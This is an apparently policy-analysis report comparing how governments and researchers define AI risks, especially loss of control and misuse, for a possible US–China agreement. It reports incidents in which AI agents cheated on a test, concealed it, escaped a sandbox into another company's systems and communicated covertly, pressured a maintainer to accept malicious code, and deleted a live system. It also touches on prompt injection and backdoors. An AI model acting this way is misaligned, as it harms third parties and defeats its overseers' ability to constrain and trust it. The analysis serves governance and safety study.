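Several observers conclude from lists like these that the major powers already agree on the most serious dangers. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank headed by Sundeep Waslekar, made the strongest version of this claim in a report launched in Geneva in July 2026. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sets out the argument that policymakers in very different political systems keep returning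 to cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control.

The article gives no rule for choosing the documents behind this finding. Its examples include laws in Brazil and South Korea, guidance from India, a draft bill in the US Congress, and the internal policies of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. These documents differ greatly in how binding they are, and a search for shared worries will nearly always find some if it does not also count the documents that leave them out. The article also cites Bessent's remark of May 2026 about keeping models from rogue actors as a sign that Washington and Beijing are converging, although China's announcement that month named no danger. Its heading refers to risks that "nobody disputes", but the text describes autonomous systems as the most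 debated of the four and the hardest to define. A shared definition would be more useful for this danger than for the other three.

The article is more convincing about models than about dangers. According to the article, South Korea's decree, a tier in TC260's framework and the US draft bill all use a figure near 10<sup>26</sup> operations to identify the most advanced systems. California's law uses the same figure. Governments may therefore be able to agree on which models to watch even if they cannot agree on what those models might do wrong.

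*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more careful method. It covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over AI but no company at the frontier. Schwab and colleagues read the primary legal texts and recorded individual provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded confirmed gaps, so their data can show a lack of convergence that a collection of favourable examples would miss.

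Schwab and her colleagues found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but that only 22 percent of all the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and the definitions appear mostly in strategies and guidance, where imprecision matters least. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample requires developers to evaluate their models. They conclude that these governments have adopted increasingly similar forms of regulation but increasingly differ in how much force they give it.

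The study is a working paper, excludes the United States and China by design, and counts duties rather than dangers. It cannot show whether those two countries fear the same things. It does suggest that a danger can appear in official documents all over the world without anyone having to define it exactly. The prohibitions in the sample concern what a person or company does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system is able to do. This matters for loss of control because rules about what people do with a system are hard to apply when an agent acts without instructions.

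The eight lists also call for caution because they are not independent of one another, which makes them weaker evidence than eight governments reaching the same conclusion separately. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, briefed the Security Council and took part in the Paris talks. Altman and Amodei also appeared at both of those meetings. The Paris text refers to the Council meeting, and the International AI Safety Report exists because of Bletchley. Two of that report's senior advisers work at Tsinghua University, so the vocabulary can also reach China through them. These links don't make the lists wrong, and a vocabulary that experts in both countries already use helps anyone drafting a definition.

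Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, says in Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. The framing matters a great deal when people have to use a list to decide a particular case.

### Does the same heading cover the same cases?

The lists diverge most sharply on cyber attack, and an American and a European official could both list "AI-enabled cyber attack" with nearly opposite cases in mind. Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to shut down a city's power grid and supervises the model at every step. Bengio and his colleagues would clearly class this as malicious use, and the EU code also covers it if the attack is large enough. California's definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover it, however much damage the gang did, because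 its cyber clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If an agent instead attacked the grid on its own initiative, California's clause would clearly apply, while the International AI Safety Report would more naturally treat the event as a loss of control, in its chapter on malfunctions.

Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU regime that found the same problem on a larger scale. The Californian law's two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterparts in the EU rules. Both sets of rules come from democracies and cover many of the same companies, so rival powers should expect at least as much difficulty agreeing on definitions.

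Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to Outlook India. This adds a further kind of danger, a rival country's technology, whoever uses it. US officials have made a similar complaint about Chinese models. Both governments could put cyber attacks on a common list while each thinks mainly of the other country's companies.

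Misuse is an equally loose heading, because hardly any list specifies who is misusing AI. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and his colleagues call the first category "malicious use" and count groups associated with states among those already using AI in cyber operations. Xiao calls the same category "misuse by non-state actors". Xiao's wording excludes governments, which makes the category far easier for two governments to discuss but also leaves out some of the best-documented cases.

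Among forms of misuse, the lists agree most closely on biological weapons. These appear in California's law, the EU code, the Paris declaration and the International AI Safety Report, and the Super Intelligence Force has a separate heading for biosecurity. In Xinhua's account of the Security Council meeting, Amodei gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. The scope of the category still varies between lists. The chapter in the International AI Safety Report covers only biological and chemical weapons, while the laws and declarations also include radiological and nuclear ones. "Biosecurity" can also include laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks, which involve no misuse of AI.

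Loss of control is on every list in some form, but the lists differ widely on how serious an incident must be to count. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, which is one of the dangers in the Chinese framework. The Paris signatories would presumably call it an "AI control incident", a phrase they use without defining it. Under California's law, the breach would not count as a catastrophe, since it killed nobody and by all public accounts caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. At most it would be evidence that such a catastrophe is possible. A policy that three Chinese agencies issued in May 2026 has a much lower threshold and could apply even to a shopping assistant. According to Outlook India, it treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents in general and requires developers to be able to detect, block and recover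 from an agent's improper behaviour.

The phrase "loss of control" doesn't always refer to AI systems. The 2025 edition of TC260's framework includes a risk of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that extremists or terrorists could get that knowledge from a model. This is a standard example of misuse in the American and European lists, so a negotiator who matched the two sides' lists by their headings alone would pair it with the wrong risk.

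### What some lists leave out

The dangers that appear on only some of the lists are a better guide to national priorities than the shared ones, and the Chinese framework has the most of them. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean analysis, finds that the framework covers all the catastrophic risks that worry Americans, along with many items that American documents lack. These include illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare", and the "information cocoons" in which personalised feeds enclose their users. The analysis concludes that Washington fears technology escaping from people, while Beijing fears it escaping from the order of state and society. This slightly overstates the contrast, since TC260 plainly worries about the first danger too, but it helps explain why a Chinese official might find an American list incomplete.

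Western lists differ on whether to include harmful content. The EU code includes harmful manipulation, and the International AI Safety Report has a chapter on influence. California's definition, the Super Intelligence Force's priorities and the Paris declaration's areas of focus omit the subject. In Washington the omission reflects concern for free speech. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance rejected what he called ideological interference in AI that could restrict free speech, Aktuálně.cz reported. His administration would see an entry for content that harms social stability as a request for censorship, whereas Chinese regulators already treat controlling such content as part of AI safety.

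People outside government raise concentration of power more readily than officials do. At the Security Council, Bengio listed it alongside misuse and loss of control, and Delangue's "asymmetry" is a closely related concern. The EU code mentions it among the further risks that companies should consider, but not among the four they must always assess. It is missing from the Super Intelligence Force's priorities and from California's definition. The United States and China are home to the companies that hold most of this power, so neither has an obvious reason to propose it as a shared danger.

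The scientists' list includes jobs as a systemic risk, and Chinese standards-writers added employment to theirs in 2025, according to OhmyNews. The Super Intelligence Force did not make jobs a priority, even though NDTV reports that alarm over possible mass job losses is an issue in the American midterm elections. The force has asked the president's science advisers to evaluate its three areas "and other concerns", so jobs may still be added. Leaving jobs out of a US-China list would probably do little harm. A country needs to know how the other defines a danger when an AI agent can cross the border, but it can respond to unemployment without that knowledge.

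The hardest item for an American delegation to accept would be a clause in the Chinese framework that has little to do with how AI behaves. According to OhmyNews, the clause classifies the loss of supplies through some countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. China's standards committee thus counts American limits on chip sales among the dangers of AI.

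## When is an AI agent out of control?

No known AI agent has ever been out of control under the strictest definitions, but under the one that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, it happened several times that summer. The definitions concern the same danger but differ on how severe and lasting it must be, what has to cause it and whose control matters. Two events in July 2026 show how much these differences matter.

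### Two cases from July 2026

The Hugging Face breach began as an internal test of hacking skill at OpenAI. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, devoted its first brief to the breach. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) gives the main findings. During the period the panel examined, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool that was not designed for communication between agents. They concealed their attempts to cheat on the test, and some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group. Their activity also reached one of OpenAI's research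 clusters.

The second case is the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the same month, in which one agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute reported on 4 August that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, with no known harm. By 1 October it had publicly described stronger network isolation and real-time monitoring, according to Eurasia Review.

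### The definitions, word by word

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report has one of the strictest definitions of loss of control: one or more general-purpose AI systems must come to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" (quoted in full in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The word "anyone's" excludes a stolen model that the thief controls and runs for his own ends. The last phrase excludes an agent that is loose on the internet if engineers know how to shut it down. Applying that phrase also requires a forecast, because somebody has to judge the chances of recovery while the event is still going on.

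The EU Code of Practice uses a broader definition, describing risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss need not be permanent, and because of the word "or", a model that people can switch off but can no longer direct would seem to qualify. "Reliably" broadens the definition further, since an off switch that works nine times out of ten is not reliable. The code lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment (goals that conflict with what people intend), deception, self-replication and power-seeking, but says only that the risk "may" emerge from these. It defines a risk rather than an incident because companies that sign the code must assess the danger before anything has gone wrong.

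The UN panel's wording is close to the European one. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The panel has "constrain" where the EU drafters have "modify", which matters for the Hugging Face breach because the agents got out of a sandbox that was supposed to constrain them. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, so he has put his name to both bodies' definitions, though only the report's 2025 definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control. He isn't necessarily contradicting himself, because the 2025 definition describes a possible scenario, whereas the panel was assessing an event that people had already stopped.

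Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, responded to this variety by dividing loss of control into three grades. They first collected definitions from the AI literature and found no consensus. They found even less agreement in industries with longer experience of safety, where "loss of control" can mean a car swerving from its driver's intended path, an aircraft leaving its flight path, a missing radioactive source or a leak of personal data. They then compared the International AI Safety Report with the EU code, chosen because many parties had negotiated both, and found that even these cover different outcomes over different periods.

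Having failed to find a usable definition, they turned to scenarios. From the literature they took twelve concrete enough to plot on a graph with two axes. One axis is severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly. The other is persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm. The grades describe regions of that graph:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain.
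- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult to contain, though people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events of the greatest severity that are also permanent, such as human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, an American government exercise that sets a level of economic damage for events of national importance. This threshold makes the scheme more definite than most, but it would be awkward in a treaty because it is calibrated to American concerns and China would have no reason to adopt it. Stix and her colleagues acknowledge that economic impact is a proxy, that the axes' scale of 0 to 100 is arbitrary, and that they don't intend any of the boundaries to be exact.

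Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that none of this work defines control itself. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and to achieve them reliably. To be in control, a person or group must be able to choose and change goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates or subsystems whose goals fit their own. If any of these fails, people can lose some control.

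On this account, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, several companies' agents might all malfunction in a port's booking system, so that ships queue offshore and food spoils. No agent is running the port or resisting its operators, but the port authority can no longer do what it set out to do. Most other definitions would not cover this case, because they concern people's control over an AI system and not over the things they use it for. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that this has long been possible. They also treat control as a matter of degree that depends on whose control is at issue and over what, so a company can lose control of a test while keeping control of its business.

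The American term, "control incident", is much narrower. It covers an agent's significant uninstructed actions only if they compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures", according to the full wording in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies have a second term, "control near-miss", for an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

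The agencies wrote this definition for investigators and did not mention catastrophe, permanence or the fate of humanity. CISA says the practices are mainly for unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices are voluntary, and operators of ordinary commercial agents may use them too.

### The choices behind the words

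A control incident is an event, while the UN panel defines loss of control as a condition. The two often occur together, but they don't have to. An agent could break into a foreign bank and stop as soon as somebody presses a button, which would be an incident even though people still largely controlled the agent. Another agent could run a power grid flawlessly for years even though its operators had lost any means of turning it off. Governments would have no incident to report in the second case, but it is arguably more dangerous.

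Safety engineers have long distinguished hazards from harm. Barrett and colleagues use a method called STAMP, in which a system is under control as long as it stays within set safety constraints. Leaving those constraints creates a hazard, which may or may not lead to harm. They also cite work that treats loss of control as a harm in itself, whatever its consequences. Two governments can leave that philosophical question open, but they have to decide whether an agreed text covers hazards. If it covers only harm, it will exclude most of the cases engineers could learn from before harm occurs.

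Severity is harder to define, but several definitions of loss of control try to include it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the RAND research institute, requires "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, experts from universities, companies and independent organisations signed a statement that refers to "catastrophic and existential risks", according to Stix and colleagues. The word "potentially" leaves the RAND definition open to broad interpretation, because almost any intrusion by a capable agent could have been catastrophic if it had hit a hospital or a dam instead.

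Some authors also reserve the term for AI that is more intelligent than people. Others, including Stuart Russell in a 2022 essay that Stix and colleagues cite, require only a "sufficiently capable machine". Using the stricter definition in a text between the United States and China would add to the confusion over "super intelligence".

The deepest dispute is over cause. The UN panel distinguishes ordinary error from misalignment in passages of its brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, and its developers can often reduce such failures by making it more competent. A misaligned system's actions consistently work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Making that system more competent can worsen the problem,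 because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

The panel places the Hugging Face breach in the second category, reasoning that no developer had assigned the agents the goal of cheating and concealing the evidence. Heidy Khlaaf objects that the model was working on the task its makers had set. They disagree about whether cheating was a new goal or merely a bad means to the assigned goal of a high score. The messages the agents exchanged may help to settle this, but probably not to everyone's satisfaction. If a treaty covered only misaligned systems, a government reluctant to admit an incident could argue for months about whether the system involved was misaligned.

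Stix and colleagues avoid this by defining loss of control so that either misalignment or a "pure malfunction" can cause it. They expect malfunctions to remain possible even if researchers solve alignment. A case from December 2025 shows why this broader definition is sensible. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at the cloud company AWS that was asked to fix a routine bug and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and her colleagues think the agent was working as designed, but the outage was just as disruptive for customers as if its goals had been misaligned.

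The American agencies leave out the agent's goals and ask whether someone instructed the action. This is more practical, but it produces hard cases. They count an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection, in which an outsider plants commands in material the agent reads, or from a backdoor deliberately built into the model. Anthropic disclosed a different kind of hard case. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, its models reached outside systems during tests because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them connected to the live internet. The testers had told the models that they were in an offline simulation. If an operator orders an attack on an imaginary target and the agent hits a real one, it is debatable whether anyone instructed the attack.

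The last choice is whether to define loss of control for a single system or for society as a whole. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising it. Bollinger and colleagues heard a lot about the passive kind in interviews with 14 practitioners. As agents prove useful, operators check their output less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Other researchers extend the idea to economies and states that gradually stop responding to human preferences.

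Human disempowerment may turn out to be the larger danger, but it is a poor subject for a first agreement between the United States and China because it has no starting date or culprit and concerns how each country runs its own offices and markets. Stix and colleagues excluded it from their study because it is so uncertain. The two governments could also leave it out of their agreement without denying that it might happen.

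### Which definitions count the two cases?

The Hugging Face breach falls outside the definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, since people regained control within days and OpenAI was running the models throughout. It is still clearly a control incident, because the agents left the environment their task was confined to and nobody had told them to. Whether it meets the other definitions is less certain.

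Under the EU wording, whether the incident counts as loss of control depends largely on whether the ability to shut a model down includes knowing when to do so. OpenAI presumably had the technical means to stop its agents, but it noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended. The word "direct" makes the case for loss of control easier, because OpenAI's testers did not direct the agents towards another company's computers. The incident fits the UN definition more clearly, since the testers also failed to constrain the agents.

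Even so, in announcing its brief, the panel claims only that the risk factors for loss of control came together, not that humans had lost control. Bengio names three of these factors: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. At OpenAI the goal was to cheat on the test, and the agents were capable enough to get into another company's systems. The environment allowed it because network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at the same time, according to Common Dreams. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable.

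The three conditions are causes, so they can't serve as a definition, but they show what a rule could target. Researchers don't yet know how to guarantee a model's goals, and states compete to increase its capabilities, so the environment is easier to change. Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and concentrate on where an AI system is deployed, what means it has to act there, and what permissions it receives. Inspectors could check whether a test network is connected to the internet far more easily than whether a model is misaligned.

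Under Stix and colleagues' scheme, the breach is probably a deviation, because it caused some harm, people contained it, and nothing made public suggests economic damage on a national scale. Under Chin and colleagues' scheme, it would be a partial loss of control, suffered by more than one party. OpenAI lost control of its test when the sensing part of its control loop failed, and Hugging Face lost control of some of its own systems until it detected the intruders. The breach did not affect humanity's ability to pursue its larger goals.

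The British runs are harder to classify because nobody was hurt. There was still a clear path to regaining control, so the 2025 International AI Safety Report's definition does not apply. Under the EU and UN definitions, the classification depends on what "reliably" means. The agents stayed within bounds in 112 of 122 runs, or about 92 percent. That rate would be poor for a lift, but the testers had deliberately removed safeguards, so it is weak evidence about control of the same models in ordinary use. Stix and colleagues' lowest grade requires some harm or inconvenience, and the main evidence for that is a maintainer who had to spend time refusing bad code.

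At least the attempt on the open-source project looks like a control incident under the American definition. The agent went well beyond the exercise by using false identities to pressure a real person, and the definition does not require the attempt to succeed. It is unclear whether all 19 actions were "significant", because the agencies have not said what the threshold is.

Eurasia Review calls the British episode a near miss, a term that could mislead translators because the American guidance defines it differently. In the article, a near miss is an event in which safeguards held and no harm followed. The article also cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which separates incidents that did harm from hazards that plausibly could. In the American guidance, a near-miss is an event in which the agent almost overstepped its limits. The British agents did overstep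 theirs, so the episode is a near miss under the article's definition but a full incident under the American one. Two governments could compare annual totals of "near misses" without noticing that they were counting different things.

| Definition | Hugging Face breach | UK institute's runs |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | No: people regained control within days | No: the institute could end the runs |
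| EU Code of Practice | Arguably: the testers did not direct the agents to Hugging Face and did not know to stop them | Doubtful: depends on whether 112 of 122 runs within bounds is "reliable" |
| UN panel | Probably, while it lasted: the sandbox failed to constrain the agents | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Only if the breach was "potentially catastrophic" | Probably not |
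| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation at most, since no harm followed |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, in part: for OpenAI and Hugging Face, not for humanity | Yes, in part: for the institute, over the limits of the exercise |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incident | Control incident, at least for the attempt to insert malicious code |

### Is the term too broad or too speculative for a treaty?

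Good evidence supports the charge of excessive breadth. An American bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, lists alternative ways an AI system might be out of control. These include a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" and one that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. The last is unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, but the harm condition seems to apply only to that item. Read literally, the bill would count a chatbot that writes 200 words when its user asked for 100. No government would accept an international duty that a chatbot could trigger thousands of times a day.

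The complaint that loss of control is speculative has become weaker. In a paper dated 23 June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that they could not validate their methods against real incidents because none had been confirmed. The Hugging Face breach happened less than three weeks later. But in the same paper, they credited a monitoring project, the Loss of Control Observatory, with documenting hundreds of real-world incidents, mostly of deceptive or disobedient behaviour that users had reported. The two statements are consistent only if "loss of control" has two meanings, an AI system's escape from human control and misbehaviour that might lead to it, so sceptics and alarmed officials can both quote the paper in support of their views.

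Stix and colleagues fear that this confusion will cause false alarms, and that people who hear too many of them will dismiss the whole danger as remote. Their grades would let a government call the Hugging Face breach a deviation without claiming that catastrophe was near or pretending that nothing had happened. The parties could also attach different duties to different grades, such as an annual exchange of engineering lessons for deviations and urgent contact for anything worse. Strict loss of control would need no duties of its own, since a clause about what to do afterwards would be useless if the event were human extinction.

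However, a graded scheme works best in hindsight, because an event's severity and persistence become clear only as it unfolds. In the first hours of a breach, the parties would have to make a provisional judgement and revise it later, and each would be tempted to start with a low grade.

Supporters of a behavioural definition want the parties to describe only what an agent did, not what it wanted or what might have followed. This largely answers the objection that the definition is speculative, because logs can show that an agent entered a system outside its task. Eurasia Review recommends that reports separate observed behaviour from researchers' hypotheses about intent, and warns that an agent's own fluent explanation can't replace network records. The two governments could also adopt a behavioural definition without agreeing on whether superintelligence is coming, or even on whether current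 models have goals.

"Control incident" is the best existing model for such a definition, but it counts only breaches of limits that the agent's operator imposed. This flaw matters more between states than within one. An American laboratory that forbids its agents all internet access will have many incidents, while a Chinese laboratory that gives them unrestricted access will have few, even if the agents behave identically. The agencies' inclusion of "implicit" limits helps, but rivals will interpret those limits differently. A better definition would also list actions that count as incidents whatever the operator's rules, such as an agent entering another organisation's computers without authority, copying its own parameters to outside machines or tampering with its monitors.

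Naming actions would also help limit the number of reports. In the TechRadar article, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. By the executive's own tally, the true number is probably over 80. Mitiga sells security services and the tally is hard to check, but even 30 in four months is a lot for a channel between governments. About half reached an outside party, and a shared definition could reasonably start with those.

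The same executive complains that the American definition leaves out actions caused by prompt injection. This exclusion makes sense for the operator, because an agent that obeys a criminal's hidden command calls for a different investigation from one that strays by itself. But a victim, such as a Chinese hospital that finds an American company's agent in its patient records, can't tell from the intrusion alone whether the agent strayed or a gang hijacked it. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering an addition to its general incident guidance that would treat misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions together. If Washington and Beijing instead adopted the narrower October wording, they would have to cover hijacked agents under misuse.

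## Who counts as a non-state actor, and what counts as misuse?

Many experts expect the United States and China to agree on misuse by non-state actors first, because neither government gains when terrorists or criminals get expert help from a frontier model. Both governments accepted the UN's 2004 legal definition of a non-state actor, although it fits AI less well than the weapons its drafters had in mind. Misuse has no agreed definition, and even some simple cases count as misuse under one proposed definition but not under another.

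### Why agreement might come here first

Xiao calls this category "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation" between the two countries. In July 2026, the chair's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks. Bessent had told CNBC something similar in May. Xiao proposes starting with cyber and biological misuse and trying voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. With a negative list, negotiators could name specific activities without having to agree on a general definition of misuse.

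In Xiao's view the main obstacles are political, and it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

In 2026, Brookings published four essays on the subject by members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. In one of them, *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan centres his argument on "malicious uplift", which he defines as "the amplification of harmful capabilities for non-state actors". These actors range from individuals to terrorist networks and criminal organisations. AI can help them do what they already do faster and on a larger scale, and it can give them abilities they lacked, such as the expertise to make a biological weapon. Chan also lists cyberattacks, phishing, target selection, rehearsing attacks against simulated defences, small autonomous drones, and deepfakes and misinformation. Washington would probably strike misinformation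 from an official text for the same free-speech reasons that the administration leaves it off its own list.

Chan's proposals depend to different degrees on agreed definitions. He wants common safety guidelines, including limits on what models will tell users about cyber, chemical and biological attacks. These would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a malicious user goes to whichever country has the least restrictive model, but the two governments would have to agree on which outputs are dangerous. He also wants them to share information about people who have tried to misuse a model, which requires some agreement on who is a threat. His emergency hotline needs almost no agreed definitions, because officials would use it to find out who was responsible for an attack. Chan's example is a group that attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from somewhere else.

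Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, supports these ideas but doubts that they will be enough. Arms control is easier when inspectors can look for something large and distinctive, and biological laboratories and computers are neither. States have never managed to set up a system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon sees some promise in screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools. But he expects such measures to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using the technology against each other, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist that both can accept. If he is right, even a perfect definition of misuse would not be enough without cooperation between the major powers.

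Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor, thinks an understanding between two governments would not be enough. Nuclear non-proliferation kept weapons from terrorists by controlling materials, by making each state regulate the companies and people in its territory, and through a consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng does not think this approach can be applied directly to AI, because AI is cheap, commercial and easy to copy, and malicious users will look for the least regulated system anywhere. A bilateral understanding would therefore be useful mainly as the start of a wider one at the UN.

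Qi Haotian, also from the Chinese side, agrees with Chan that cooperation is achievable but gives a less tidy picture of the danger. Qi describes harm as the interaction of five dimensions:

- how much AI adds to an actor's baseline skills;
- how far automation increases the speed and scale of the harm;
- how hard it is to tell who is responsible;
- whether the actor combines AI with another sensitive field, such as biology, chemistry or autonomous weapons;
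- how weak the surrounding institutions are, including cooperation between police forces and courts and the accountability of online platforms.

Qi expects the most serious risks to come from AI tools combined with the conditions in which they are used. An AI tool for biological design is most dangerous where laboratories have little oversight and materials cross borders easily, while a deepfake does limited harm unless it is part of a coordinated campaign in a fragile society. This explains well how harm happens, but it would be awkward as a definition of misuse, because the same request to the same model could count as misuse in a country with lax laboratories but not in one with strict ones. Each government could also blame the other's institutions.

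### Testing the UN's definition of the actor

Qi also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate states from non-state actors, since companies, research communities and individual developers often work where state regulation and non-state use meet. The best available attempt at a definition is a footnote to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The footnote defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. The Council limited this definition to "the purpose of this resolution only", so it does not automatically apply to AI.

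The United States and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, accepted Resolution 1540. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, writes that the permanent members began exchanging drafts in October 2003, about six months before the Council adopted the text. China agreed last, and only after the drafters removed the word "interdict", which recalled an American-led scheme for stopping suspect shipments. China seems to have been more concerned about enforcement than about who counted as a non-state actor.

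Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor works poorly for proxies. Read literally, it would include a militia that a government secretly arms and directs, because secret backing is hardly lawful authority. The government could then deny responsibility for the militia. The resolution limits this advantage by also forbidding states to give any support to non-state actors seeking the weapons it covers, so a government that disowned its militia would still have broken the rules by helping it seek them. An AI agreement that borrowed the definition without the ban on support would lack this protection.

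Some cases remain doubtful even with the ban. Datan finds it unclear whether the resolution could have covered the nuclear black market run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had close ties to the state. AI could make such cases more common. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI might shorten the decades of training, supplies and funding needed to build a proxy network, though this is its least confident forecast because there is no precedent.

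Criminals whom a government tolerates are easier to classify. If the police leave a ransomware gang alone as long as it robs only foreigners, the gang is still a non-state actor, because it lacks the state's lawful authority. It is harder to say what the state owes the gang's victims. Resolution 1540 requires governments to "adopt and enforce" laws against non-state actors who pursue the weapons it covers, so tolerating them would be a breach, but it imposes no such duty on governments to act against gangs that use AI to steal.

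The UN definition of a non-state actor does not suit AI companies well. OpenAI and DeepSeek operate lawfully, but they probably count as non-state actors because they do not normally act for a state when they train a model. The definition's coverage of lawful companies hardly mattered in 2004, because a private company has no legitimate reason to own a nuclear weapon, but private companies make most frontier models. Under this definition, Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors would prevent these companies from having the models they make.

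An AI agreement would have to exempt legitimate developers, but the US and China might not agree on which developers are legitimate. For example, US agencies accused six Chinese firms in September of copying American models, and American negotiators might want to count those firms as misusers.

A lone user of an open-weight model fits the definition, but governments may not know that this person exists. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, recently co-wrote a paper on AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Belfer Center. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, he says that anyone can find about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that users have retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. Such retraining costs a few thousand dollars at most. Casper expects most serious threats to come from open-weight models and closed ones with poor safeguards.

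Suppose a man in Texas plans an attack with a Chinese model that a volunteer in Germany has altered. If governments followed the pattern of Resolution 1540, the United States would be responsible for policing him because he is in its territory. American officials would surely want to hold Beijing responsible for the model's release as well. A Chinese delegation might respond with the argument in Qi's essay against "broad limitations on capability diffusion" and for restricting only clearly defined high-risk uses.

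### How the word "terrorist" stalled a treaty

Referring to "terrorists" instead of non-state actors may not help negotiators avoid these problems, because the UN has struggled to define terrorism. In December 1996, the General Assembly set up a committee to draft treaties against terrorism, and its members have never finished the comprehensive one. By 2002 they had provisionally agreed on most of its 27 articles, according to a UN press release from that year, but not on the definition of terrorism or on article 18, which sets out where the treaty applies.

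Delegations disagreed over whether article 18 should exempt the acts of "armed forces" or those of the "parties" to a conflict, and over whether it should mention foreign occupation. The wording could determine whether a guerrilla who attacks an occupying army is a terrorist. UN News' *Despite Annan's call for anti-terrorism pact by year's end* describes the same disagreement a few years later, over whether the exemption for armed forces should extend to resistance groups fighting colonial domination and foreign occupation.

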